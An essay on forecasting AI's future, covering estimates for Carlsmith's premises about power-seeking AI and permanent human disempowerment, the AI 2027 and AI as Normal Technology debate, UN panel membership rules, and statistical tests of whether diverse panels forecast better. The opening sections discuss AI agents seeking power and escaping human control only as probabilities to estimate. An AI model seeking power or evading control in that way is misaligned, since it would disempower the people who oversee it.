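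Opponents can also divide an argument into premises and compare their probabilities for each. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this possible in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises about events by 2070:

1. People will be able to build highly capable AI agents that plan ahead.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Building agents that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still seem worth using.
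4. Some of the agents in use will seek power in very harmful ways.
5. This will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gave a risk of about 5 per cent.

Specialists reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. One divided the argument into three steps instead of six, assigned them probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, and reached about 77 per cent. Another objected that the report's structure leads readers to low estimates, because it lists what must go wrong rather than what must go right. If catastrophe requires six events, each 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones, its probability is 26 per cent, but it rises to 74 per cent if survival requires six such events instead. Sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023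 project also disagreed about which outcome needed the longer chain of events.

*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes how Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to review the argument and estimate the probability of its premises. They put the overall risk at 1 per cent. They gave the disempowerment premise 5 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 40, and the final premise 40 per cent, compared with his 95.

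The superforecasters' figures for those two premises multiply to 2 per cent, and Carlsmith's multiply to 38 per cent. For the superforecasters' overall 1 per cent to be the product of their figures for the premises, they would have to give the first four premises together a probability of 50 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent in Carlsmith's report. But a group's typical answers to the parts of an argument needn't multiply to its typical answer to the whole, so an organiser who combines a mixed panel's answers premise by premise can publish a probability that no member holds. If one person gives two premises 10 and 90 per cent, and another gives them 90 and 10, each thinks the conclusion is 9 per cent likely. Averaging their answers to each premise first gives 50 per cent for each premise and 25 per cent for the conclusion.

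The superforecasters also gave a 40 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6 per cent chance that AI would escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplied, these give 2.4 per cent, which is higher than the 1 per cent they gave for 2070. The later deadline may explain some of the difference. That would fit the 2023 project, in which sceptics had a longer timescale in mind.

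Carlsmith wrote that he had not moved heavily towards the superforecasters' estimates. The reviews did show that one thing the two sides disagree about is whether people could stop harmful AI systems before losing control permanently. But the forecasts are about "disempowerment by 2070", so nobody will know for decades whose was better, and somebody would still have to find earlier signs of disempowerment.

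### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

The best-known recent attempt to find such signs involved the group behind *AI 2027*, which expects AI to transform the world within about ten years, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect it to spread slowly. Members of the two teams have debated in pairs, and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the first team's view of their biggest disagreement. That team thinks AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years and then overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they think a middle ground is hard to find.

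In July 2025 members of both teams attended a workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Both teams then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together and written the first draft. Asterisk published it later that year.

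They agreed that AI systems would soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, and that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also thought "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do at least as well, faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. They disagreed about how much one can infer about real work from benchmark scores. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least 50 years.

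A panel predicting benchmark scores for 2027 would therefore have gained little from recruiting both teams, even though they are known as opposites. The choice between them would make a very large difference to a forecast of employment in 2045.

The agreement is also hard to score, because several of the shared predictions are only that something is "possible" or would not be very surprising, and almost any outcome is compatible with that. Part of the discussion is also spent defining terms, since people use "strong AGI" to mean different things. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A forecasting question can test the factual and causal premises, but opponents must agree on definitions before writing it, and no outcome will settle a moral dispute.

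Nothing yet shows that the exchange improved either team's forecasts. Between the two publications, three *AI 2027* authors moved their median dates for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, from 2031 to 2035 and from 2031 to 2033. They attributed this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, not to the debate. In 2026 the group shifted back toward thinking that AI could take over AI research sooner.

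The pace of AI research is also the most promising test between the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. According to Asterisk, both teams expected partial automation to speed up research, "but not dramatically so". METR's rough estimate is that development at Anthropic has doubled in speed, but neither team had said in advance what speed-up would count as dramatic. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore treat a doubling as the ordinary effect of a good tool, while the *AI 2027* group can treat it as the start of recursive self-improvement. The teams said in 2025 that they were working on measures to distinguish between the futures they predict. Those measures will be most useful if each team also states how far a given result would change its forecast.

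## Is legitimacy a separate reason for a diverse panel?

An organiser who can't show that outsiders make a forecast more accurate may still have good reasons to invite them. According to the University of Michigan's account of de Oliveira and Nisbett's research, a diverse board or jury can help ensure that a varied population's interests get a fair hearing, even though a diverse crowd is usually little better at predicting a number. An AI forecasting panel predicts numbers, but a fair hearing may matter there too, because governments may use its forecasts to decide what to regulate and which workers to retrain.

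### Arguments that don't depend on accuracy

One argument for a mixed panel is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, as Cremer and Kemp argued about existential risk. A panel's forecast that AI will do most call-centre work by 2030, for example, could lead a government to stop training call-centre staff. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports a similar argument at the United Nations, where Uruguay, speaking for a bloc of developing countries, called for their "fair inclusion" in shaping how the world governs AI.

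A second argument is that overestimates and underestimates harm different people. If the call-centre forecast is too high, trainees lose a career they could have had, and if it is too low, thousands of people train for jobs that disappear. Squared error penalises a ten-point miss equally in either direction, and evidence about AI cannot show which mistake is worse. A panel drawn from one group may not notice that it has made that judgement for everyone else.

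Whoever writes the questions decides what governments will learn about. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that industry funds much AI research, which favours commercial applications over research on social effects. A panel with the same priorities could forecast benchmark scores very accurately but never ask about AI's effects on call centres, and no scoring rule would penalise the organiser for leaving that question out.

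People may be more willing to trust a panel that includes people like them, and an accurate forecast is of little use to a government that doesn't believe it. Britain's representative told the General Assembly that a panel's legitimacy and the wide use of its reports depended on trust in its independence, rigour and ability to reflect diverse perspectives.

This last argument is about perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a panel, which a survey can measure. The others are about whether people have good reason to accept it, which is a moral question. An organiser who hides a panel's funding might win trust without deserving it, and a fairly chosen panel might still be unpopular. If experiments found that a panel's membership had no effect on trust, only the last argument would fail.

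The argument about having a say is weaker for an expert panel than for an elected body. A computer scientist from Kenya may know a lot about AI in Kenya, but Kenyans didn't choose that person to speak for them. The United Nations' *FAQ* about its AI panel says the panel represents no country or group of countries, but also that its design gives underrepresented regions "a voice". An organiser who wants the consent of affected people, as well as knowledge about them, would need something like the citizens' assemblies Cremer and Kemp proposed.

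### Landemore's argument that inclusion makes groups wiser

Landemore thinks societies can have both fairness and good judgment. She argues that politics is uncertain, so nobody can know in advance which problems a society will face or whose knowledge it will need. A group selected for competence might do better for a while, but it will eventually need someone it excluded, and that mistake could be very harmful. Including everyone is therefore the easiest way to get the necessary range of views. She also thinks that discussion filters out bad contributions, so an uninformed person may slow a decision but won't make it worse.

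Anyone choosing an AI panel by past accuracy faces a serious problem. The forecasters' track records will mostly cover questions about benchmarks and revenue, but the most important fact in 2040 may concern electricity supply, labour law or something nobody has thought of.

Romaniega objects that Landemore bases the argument on the Hong–Page theorem, whose assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. Under those assumptions, a large enough random group always reaches the best answer, and its members always end up agreeing. Romaniega says this contradicts Landemore's view that real deliberation rarely ends in unanimity, so she must give up at least one of the assumptions. He also says she misreads the diversity prediction theorem when she claims that a unit of diversity always reduces error as much as a unit of ability.

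Romaniega's strongest reply starts from her own premise that nobody knows what problems are coming. If so, nobody knows whether the people included will be able to handle them, so uncertainty is also a reason to select for ability. One option is to include only people above some threshold of competence. Romaniega prefers to include everyone, giving each person a weight of at least one and more weight to those who are likely to reason well. He presents this as a proposal to test, and he still considers diversity one important factor among others.

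Romaniega's objections refute Landemore's claim to have a mathematical proof, but they don't show that excluding people is safe. Landemore's argument, like the Hong–Page model, applies better to a panel's search for evidence than to averaging its forecasts.

### The case for considering only accuracy

People who would judge a forecast only by its accuracy can cite weather forecasting as an example. Nobody asks whether storm forecasters come from the coastal towns in a storm's path, and if a more representative team misjudged the storm, the residents of those towns would suffer most. Similarly, call-centre workers may gain more from an accurate forecast made by strangers than from an inaccurate one made partly by their colleagues.

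Representation can also weaken the incentive to be honest. The Brier score gives people a reason to report their true beliefs only if they care about their score. Someone who joins a panel to defend an industry or a region may care more about the policy that follows, and can move the panel's mean forecast by exaggerating. On this view, elected politicians should settle conflicts between interests after seeing an honest estimate.

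The argument for having the most accurate people estimate an answer is strong when forecasters have good records on similar questions. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts daily, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI's effects 25 years ahead, so the argument is hard to apply to a question about 2050. It also gives no basis for choosing which questions to ask, and even a perfectly accurate forecast is little help to people who need a different question answered.

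### How official panels choose their members

Official bodies that advise governments have had to settle these disputes in their rules. The four in the table mainly assess evidence and give advice, but some of their work concerns the future.

| Body | What the rules balance | Who selects | Is forecasting accuracy tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report | Countries, alongside international organisations | Each government or organisation names its own member | No |
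| UN scientific panel on AI | Region, gender, discipline and level of technological development | The Secretary-General recommends a list and the General Assembly appoints it | No |
| US federal advisory committees | Points of view and the committee's functions | Usually the agency that receives the advice | Not under the balance rule |
| Author teams of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Scientific views, region, gender and experience of the IPCC | Scientists whom governments have elected, choosing mainly from government nominees | No |

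The International AI Safety Report began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out its rules. Governments nominate the members of the advisory panel, but the chair decides the report's content. Members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

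Balancing a panel by country doesn't balance it by profession. The UK government's July 2025 list of members for the *International AI Safety Report* panel includes a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Sony's chief technology officer and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Country balance also depends on governments staying involved. The second report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), names the countries and organisations behind the panel, and the United States is not among them. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, had criticised the original project for its narrow scope and limited set of stakeholders.

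By the second report, the country nominees gave only technical feedback, and an independent writing team had full discretion over the content. For forecasts, the writers drew on research by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and by the Forecasting Research Institute. So the people who gave the report its international standing were mostly not the ones who made the forecasts.

The UN panel has more detailed rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) allows no more than two of the panel's 40 members to share a nationality, and no more than two to share an employer or other affiliation. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) limited nationality but not affiliation, and didn't mention countries' levels of technological development. By August, negotiators had added the affiliation limit and a mention of technological development. More than 2,600 people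 from over 140 countries applied, and three UN bodies reviewed them, according to a United Nations statement. The final list had 19 women and 21 men.

The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel's members come from 37 countries. It also cites the panel's figures that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Under the nationality limit, the two countries together can hold at most four of the 40 seats. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* objects that this limit may exclude world-class talent. The limit may also keep out people who know what the leading companies are building. It prevents one country's assumptions from dominating the panel, but nobody has tested whether that effect is larger than any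 loss of expertise.

Nationality is also a poor guide to members' interests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four panel members work mainly for big American technology companies. At most two members can be American, so at least two of those four must have been selected under another nationality. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges close links between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN's rules require members to disclose conflicts of interest but don't limit how many members may have one.

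In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 instead requires committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". This comes closer to requiring ideological diversity than a nationality limit does, and a committee made up entirely of Americans can satisfy it. But the agency that wants the advice usually decides which points of view matter, and courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce the requirement.

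In the IPCC, governments help define the questions and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. But an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, and an AI forecast can be out of date within a year.

Governments disagreed about how far the UN should copy this model. Developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Council's author, Tony Oweke, had negotiated for the developing countries, so he isn't a neutral witness. But the dispute shows that responsiveness to governments and independence from them, two common demands that can each give a panel legitimacy, can conflict.

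### Does membership change trust?

Reactions to the UN panel suggest that a balanced list doesn't persuade everyone. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 of the UN's 193 member states voted in favour, 2 voted against and 2 abstained. Mexico praised the list's balance. Ukraine abstained and objected that the expert nominated by Russia helped to manage a state-owned bank. The United States voted against and called the panel "significant overreach" by the UN. The Inquirer reported that an American official also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel.

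A different mix of members might have satisfied Ukraine, but it wouldn't have addressed the American objection to the UN's role. Governments vote for diplomatic reasons, so the result is weak evidence of whether the public trusts the panel. To measure public trust, researchers need to show similar people different panels and change nothing else.

In *All Male Panels?* (2019), the political scientists Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo showed a nationally representative sample of Americans a fictional committee of eight state legislators, which was either all men or half women. People considered the process more legitimate when the committee was balanced, whether it increased or reduced penalties for sexual harassment. They were also more willing to accept a decision that went against women's interests when it came from a balanced committee.

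This is good evidence that membership can change perceived legitimacy. However, a balanced committee also made people more accepting of a decision that harmed the group it had included, so an organiser could use a diverse panel to win acceptance for a bad forecast. The experiment concerned gender and political decisions, and there seems to be no published experiment that varies the membership of an AI forecasting panel and measures trust in its forecast.

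Such an experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could show 2,000 people the same forecast, tell half that the panel came from one country and half that it came from many, and ask whether they trusted the forecast. If about half the people in each group said yes, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 6 percentage points. To find out whether people trust panels that include people like themselves, they would also have to compare the effect on people who share a background with the added members with the effect on people who don't. Detecting a 6-point difference between those two effects would take about 8,000 people.

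### When a region has no scored forecasters

Suppose a development bank wants to know what share of West African firms will use AI every day by the end of 2030. The panel's organiser accepts only people with good records on at least 20 resolved questions. Twelve people qualify, all in Europe and North America, and their mean forecast is 30 per cent. Ama, an economist in Accra, forecasts 18 per cent, but she has no record because no tournament has ever recruited in her region. The rule is the same for everyone, but meeting it depends on past opportunity as well as skill.

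If the organiser adds Ama with equal weight, the mean falls to 29.1 per cent. The risk to accuracy is small. If her errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the panel's mean, adding her makes the forecast worse only if her typical error is more than 81 per cent larger than the mean's. Even if it is two and a half times as large, the expected squared error rises by only about 7 per cent. But her influence on the forecast is also small, especially if the organiser publishes the median.

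Giving Ama half the total weight would move the forecast to 24 per cent. If she is as accurate as the panel's mean, this would cut the expected squared error by a quarter. If her typical error is two and a half times as large, the expected squared error would more than double. Romaniega's approach would avoid that risk but leave her with almost no influence. If each scored forecaster had a weight of three and Ama a weight of one, the forecast would be 29.7 per cent.

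Ama and others from the region could have much more influence over the question itself. Suppose only one business in ten is officially registered, and that by 2030, 30 per cent of registered businesses and 4 per cent of the rest use AI every day. The right answer is 30 per cent if "firms" means registered businesses, but 6.6 per cent if it also includes market traders and family workshops. The choice of definition matters far more here than the choice of forecasters, and a European panel might not realise that "firms" could be defined in more than one way.

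The organiser could therefore have one panel, mostly from West Africa, choose the questions and definitions, and another, selected for accuracy, estimate the answers. This gives affected people a real say without putting untested forecasts into the average. The first panel should finish before it sees any estimates, so it can't adjust a definition to get a convenient number. Its members may still prefer questions that serve their own interests, such as ones that make the region look attractive to investors. The forecasters would also need local evidence, which Ama could supply in writing.

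The people who choose the questions shouldn't vote on the answers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a separate Advisory Council for the UN panel, to encourage political support. The council could change the wording of a report if two-thirds of its members agreed. That may be a reasonable way to settle disputed wording, but if a council voted to change an estimate from 30 per cent to 20, the new figure would be negotiated and nobody could treat it as a forecast.

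The organiser could also publish the regional forecast beside the main one, with the number of people behind each and their track records. The bank would then see that people in the region expect much slower adoption, and it could ask why. The UN panel's first report was more restrictive and included only findings with broad scientific consensus. That rule makes a report harder to attack, but it can exclude this kind of disagreement.

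A separate regional figure needs more than one forecaster. If the organiser finds four more forecasters like Ama, and individual answers in the region have a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean of the five will typically be about 4.5 points from the mean of a very large regional group. Publishing two figures lets officials quote whichever suits them, so the organiser should say beforehand which one is the panel forecast.

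None of these arrangements gives West African forecasters the track record they lack. The organiser could invite them to answer short-term questions straight away, publish their forecasts separately, and admit them to the main panel under the same rule as everyone else once 20 questions have resolved. At five resolved questions a quarter, that would take a year. Some of the questions should be about West African businesses. Otherwise, the record would mainly show how well they follow American benchmarks.

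## How could one show that diversity itself made a panel more accurate?

Suppose the development bank adds ten West African forecasters to its panel, and the panel scores better the following year. Diversity could be the reason, but so could the panel's larger size. The newcomers may also be more skilled or work harder, the members may have found better data, or that year's questions may have been easier.

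A mixed panel and a uniform panel that answer the same questions can still differ in size, skill, effort and information, any of which could affect their accuracy. Forecasting even a few days later can give a panel new information, as when OpenAI announced o3 partway through AI Digest's survey. Chance could also explain why one panel did better. Pescetelli and colleagues compared two large groups, and one unusually good forecaster could have made either look better.

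### A fair test of composition

A better test starts with one large pool of forecasters, for example 100 engineers, 100 economists and 100 historians of technology.

1. Before anyone forecasts, the researchers write down what counts as a mixed panel, which panels they will compare and how they will combine the forecasts.
2. Everyone privately answers the same questions in the same week, for the same pay. They do their own research, because a common briefing could erase the differences that the test is about.
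3. When a first batch of questions resolves, the researchers calculate each person's record.
4. A computer draws thousands of panels of 12, some from a single profession and some with four people from each. It keeps mixed and uniform panels whose members have equally good records on average.
5. The researchers combine every panel's forecasts by the same rule and score them on a later batch of questions.

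Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) used this kind of resampling in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, drawing 250 random crowds at each of several sizes from 5 to 75. Resampling removes much of the luck in who ends up on which panel, but it doesn't add evidence about the world, because all the panels forecast the same outcomes.

The researchers also have to choose the right panel for comparison. Suppose the engineers' average forecast for some event is 20 per cent, the economists' is 30 and the historians' is 40, while a large mixed panel's is 30. If the event happens, the three uniform panels' Brier scores average 0.497 and the mixed panel scores 0.490. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.097 and 0.090. The mixed panel wins by 0.007 either way, which is the variance of the three professions' averages. It is therefore guaranteed to beat the uniform panels' average score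 whenever the professions disagree, and one could calculate the margin before the outcome is known. A more demanding comparison is with a panel from whichever profession did best on the first batch.

Matching on past accuracy is difficult. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at only 0.12 to 0.14 with the accuracy of their individual forecasts in the next. A person's average accuracy should be easier to predict than the accuracy of a single forecast, but a short record still contains a lot of luck.

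Luck in forecasters' past records can bias a test that compares diverse and uniform panels matched on those records. Say engineers average a Brier score of 0.20 and historians 0.24 (lower is better), and half of the variation in records within each profession is luck. Historians with records of 0.20 have probably been luckier than usual, and their expected later score is 0.22. A panel that mixes them with engineers who also scored 0.20 would look evenly matched with an all-engineer panel, but its members would be less accurate on average. Researchers can correct for this by moving each record halfway towards the average for that person's profession before matching.

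By the diversity prediction theorem, a mixed panel's mean forecast is more accurate than a single-profession panel's only if mixing professions increases the spread of forecasts by more than it increases the average individual error. The researchers should therefore report both quantities. They should also compare panels without matching members on individual accuracy, because an organiser who recruits typical historians gets their typical accuracy, not that of a specially selected few.

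The result can also depend on how the forecasts are combined. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), diversity improves an average of point estimates but can harm an average of probabilities. The mean probability still can't score worse than its members do on average, but it is often too close to 50 per cent when they disagree. Satopää and colleagues saw this when they replaced members of forecasting teams with people who had worked alone and whose forecasts probably differed more.

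One alternative to the mean is the probit average, which converts each probability into a position on a bell curve, averages the positions and converts the result back. For forecasts of 2 and 40 per cent, the mean is 21 per cent and the probit average is about 12. A mixed panel could be less accurate than its comparison panel under one rule and more accurate under the other, so the researchers should choose both rules in advance and report both results.

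### Testing discussion separately

So far, the people on these panels have not talked to each other. To learn whether diversity also improves discussion, the researchers need four kinds of panel, with people randomly assigned to talk or work alone. The Brier scores below are invented.

| Panel | Members work alone | Members discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.200 | 0.170 |
| Mixed | 0.190 | 0.165 |

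Mixing the panel improves the score by 0.010 when people work alone and by 0.005 when they talk. Someone who compared only a mixed panel that talked with a uniform panel that didn't would find an improvement of 0.035 and might wrongly credit diversity with all of it.

Once panelists have discussed a question, a computer can't regroup their answers into new panels, because each person's answer depends on who else was in the room. Each discussion therefore counts as one observation. Forty mixed and forty uniform panels of 12 would need 960 people, plus those who work alone.

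*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of discussion but not of diversity. It used data from 982 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that randomly assigned participants to teams or to work alone, and the teams were more accurate. More cooperative teams also did better than less cooperative ones, but the experiment didn't control how much teams cooperated, so better forecasters may simply have cooperated more. Nor did it vary the mix of people, 83 per cent of whom were men and 74 per cent US citizens.

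All panels that discuss their forecasts should also follow the same instructions about reaching agreement. In Pescetelli and colleagues' experiment, forecasts that groups had to agree on had a fitted Brier score of 0.059, compared with 0.075 for members' private forecasts after discussion. The difference was not statistically significant under their stricter test, but it is larger than many plausible effects of diversity.

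### Bias, information and noise

If mixed panels are more accurate, the next question is what diversity changed. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides the sources of forecasting accuracy into bias, information and noise. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecaster's judgment that varies with what will happen. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome.

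They illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the probability of two heads. The table adds the average Brier score each forecaster would get.

| What the forecaster knows or believes | Forecast (%) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25 | 0.188 |
| Knows the result of the first toss | 0 or 50 | 0.125 |
| Wrongly thinks heads comes up 60 per cent of the time | 36 | 0.200 |
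| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0 or 50 | 0.250 |

The person who knows the first toss and the person who saw an unrelated one both forecast 0 per cent half the time and 50 per cent the other half. Their forecasts look the same in a list, so the only way to tell whose are informed and whose are noise is to compare the forecasts with the outcomes of many rounds.

For real events, the model adds up all the relevant signals, past and future, into a hidden quantity Z\*, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster picks up some relevant signals and some irrelevant ones, which together form an impression, Z. Then:

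bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

information = cov(Z, Z\*)

noise = var(Z) − cov(Z, Z\*)

Z\* has a variance of 1, so information ranges from 0 to 1. The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise when they turn Z into a probability.

Nobody can observe Z or Z\*, but researchers can estimate the three components from many forecasts and outcomes. They fit the model to two groups together and calculate how the expected Brier score would change if one group had the other's bias, information or noise.

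How much each of these changes improves the score depends on their order. Suppose an event happens half the time, Dan's forecasts jump randomly between 0 and 100 per cent, and Eve is always right. Dan scores 0.5 on average. If he loses his noise first, he says 50 per cent and scores 0.25, and gaining Eve's information then lowers his score to 0. If he gains her information first, the noise keeps his score at 0.5, and removing it then accounts for the whole improvement of 0.5. Satopää and colleagues average over the possible orders, which here credits noise with 0.375 of the improvement and information with 0.125.

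A diversity test would compare the combined forecasts of uniform and mixed panels. Bias should be lower in the mixed panels if engineers tend to expect too much change and economists too little. Information should be higher if members know different facts and the panel forecast reflects them. Noise should be lower if the professions react to different irrelevant news. But averaging treats all disagreement as noise and can discard something only one member knows, so a test might find no gain in information only because the researchers combined the forecasts the wrong way.

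### Where forecasting gains have come from

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to geopolitical tournaments held from 2011 to 2015. The table shows how much each component reduced the Brier score 30 days before a question resolved, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with training in probability, against individuals without | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
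| Trained teams, against trained individuals | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| Superforecasters, against ordinary trained teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 |

Reducing noise accounted for the largest part of every gain, even though the tournament's organisers had designed the training to reduce bias. The researchers estimate that eliminating noise would cut a typical comparison group's score by about half, while eliminating bias or achieving perfect information would each cut it by about a quarter. Superforecasters had earned their places and were not randomly assigned, so comparing them with other forecasters shows only how the two groups differed.

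None of these comparisons varied a panel's diversity, but they suggest how diversity could improve accuracy. Any panel can reduce noise by averaging its forecasts. In the 2022 study, averaging untrained people's probabilities improved the Brier score by about 0.07 through lower noise and worsened it by about 0.02 through greater bias and lost information. Larger crowds added only a little more. A uniform panel therefore gets much of the available noise reduction. To do better, a mixed panel would have to reduce bias, add information or remove noise that members of one profession share.

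The model would be less reliable for AI because it assumes that events are independent. In the tournaments, people's forecasts on one event had an average correlation of only 0.12 with their forecasts on another, but many AI questions depend on the same underlying progress. A model fitted to three years of unexpectedly fast progress would classify everyone's low forecasts as bias, and couldn't show whether the same people would also forecast too low in a slower period.

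### How many questions would the test need?

A small real advantage is hard to detect because the outcome of a single question affects Brier scores so much. Suppose a uniform panel says 20 per cent, a mixed panel says 30, and the true probability is 30. The mixed panel scores better by 0.15 if the event happens and worse by 0.05 if it doesn't. Its average advantage over many such questions is 0.01, but the standard deviation of the difference on a single question is about 0.09.

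Take a slightly lower standard deviation of 0.08. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.01 at the 5 per cent significance level, the researchers need:

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.08/0.01)² ≈ 502 questions

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The calculation assumes independent questions. If they come in groups of ten, such as ten benchmarks that one new AI system could push up together, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the number becomes:

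502 × (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 1,860 questions

That is 186 groups of questions, each about a separate development in AI. Adding questions to each group hardly helps, since even with a thousand per group the researchers would need about 151 groups. Language models could make the questions easier to write, but they can't supply that many separate developments to ask about.

A larger effect would take far fewer questions to detect, because the required number falls with the square of the difference. Working in teams improved untrained forecasters' Brier score from 0.22 to 0.18. If diversity helped as much, about 31 independent questions would be enough, or 116 in correlated groups of ten. Finding no benefit in a few dozen questions would therefore be evidence against a very large effect but not against a modest one.

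Detecting a modest effect takes far more resolved questions than AI forecasting panels produce. LEAP has only 60 to 70 questions a year. If every one resolved within a year, reaching 500 would take about eight years and reaching 1,860 nearly thirty, but many of them are about 2030 or later. After about three years, the XPT had only 38 resolved questions across all its subjects.

Larger programmes have also struggled to produce enough questions. Lecture slides by Satopää (2023), also titled *Bias, Information, Noise*, report that the four geopolitical tournaments had over 500 questions in total and more than 20,000 forecasters. The comparisons in the 2021 paper used between 87 and 191 questions each. Even with 191 independent questions, a study with the same standard deviation could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.016. Simulations in *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting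 the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) showed that 64 matches were too few to identify the best forecasters.

### When the outcome is decades away

Nobody can score a forecast of employment in 2045 for many years. Researchers can instead score forecasts of short-range indicators, such as how many firms will have stopped hiring for certain jobs by the end of next year, but accuracy on these may not carry over to long-range questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) calls proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive", and in the XPT people's short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

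The source of an advantage can change within weeks. In the geopolitical tournaments, 60 days before a question resolved, trained teams' advantage over trained individuals came more from lower bias. As the date approached, it came more from better information. A test on next year's indicators might therefore measure diversity's effect on information but miss its effect on bias in twenty-year forecasts.

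Another substitute is to score people on how well they predict other experts' forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe one such method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organiser divides forecasters with good records into two separate groups, and each person predicts the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

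Researchers tested the idea on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten outcomes about three and a half weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They told each participant, at random, that prizes would depend on accuracy, on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or on a lottery. The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, so lower figures are better.

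| Basis for prizes | Error of middle estimate | Error of full range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People who predicted superforecasters' forecasts gave middle estimates about as accurate as those of people who predicted the outcomes themselves. They did slightly worse when the researchers scored the whole range of values each group gave. This is good evidence that the method can motivate careful work on short-range questions, but it doesn't show that experts' forecasts for 2045 are close to the truth.

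Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people might coordinate their answers, put in little effort, or adjust for a bias they expect in the other group. They also note that someone might leave out a fact that the other group is unlikely to know, such as one from an untranslated article in an uncommon language. They reply that if each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

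But people with the same background don't have independent chances of finding the article. If nobody on the other team reads the language it is written in, they will probably all miss it. The forecaster who has read it then gets a better score by ignoring it, so the method discourages people from using the information that a diverse panel is supposed to add. Including readers of that language on both teams would reduce the problem, but the organiser would then have no uniform panel to compare with the mixed one.
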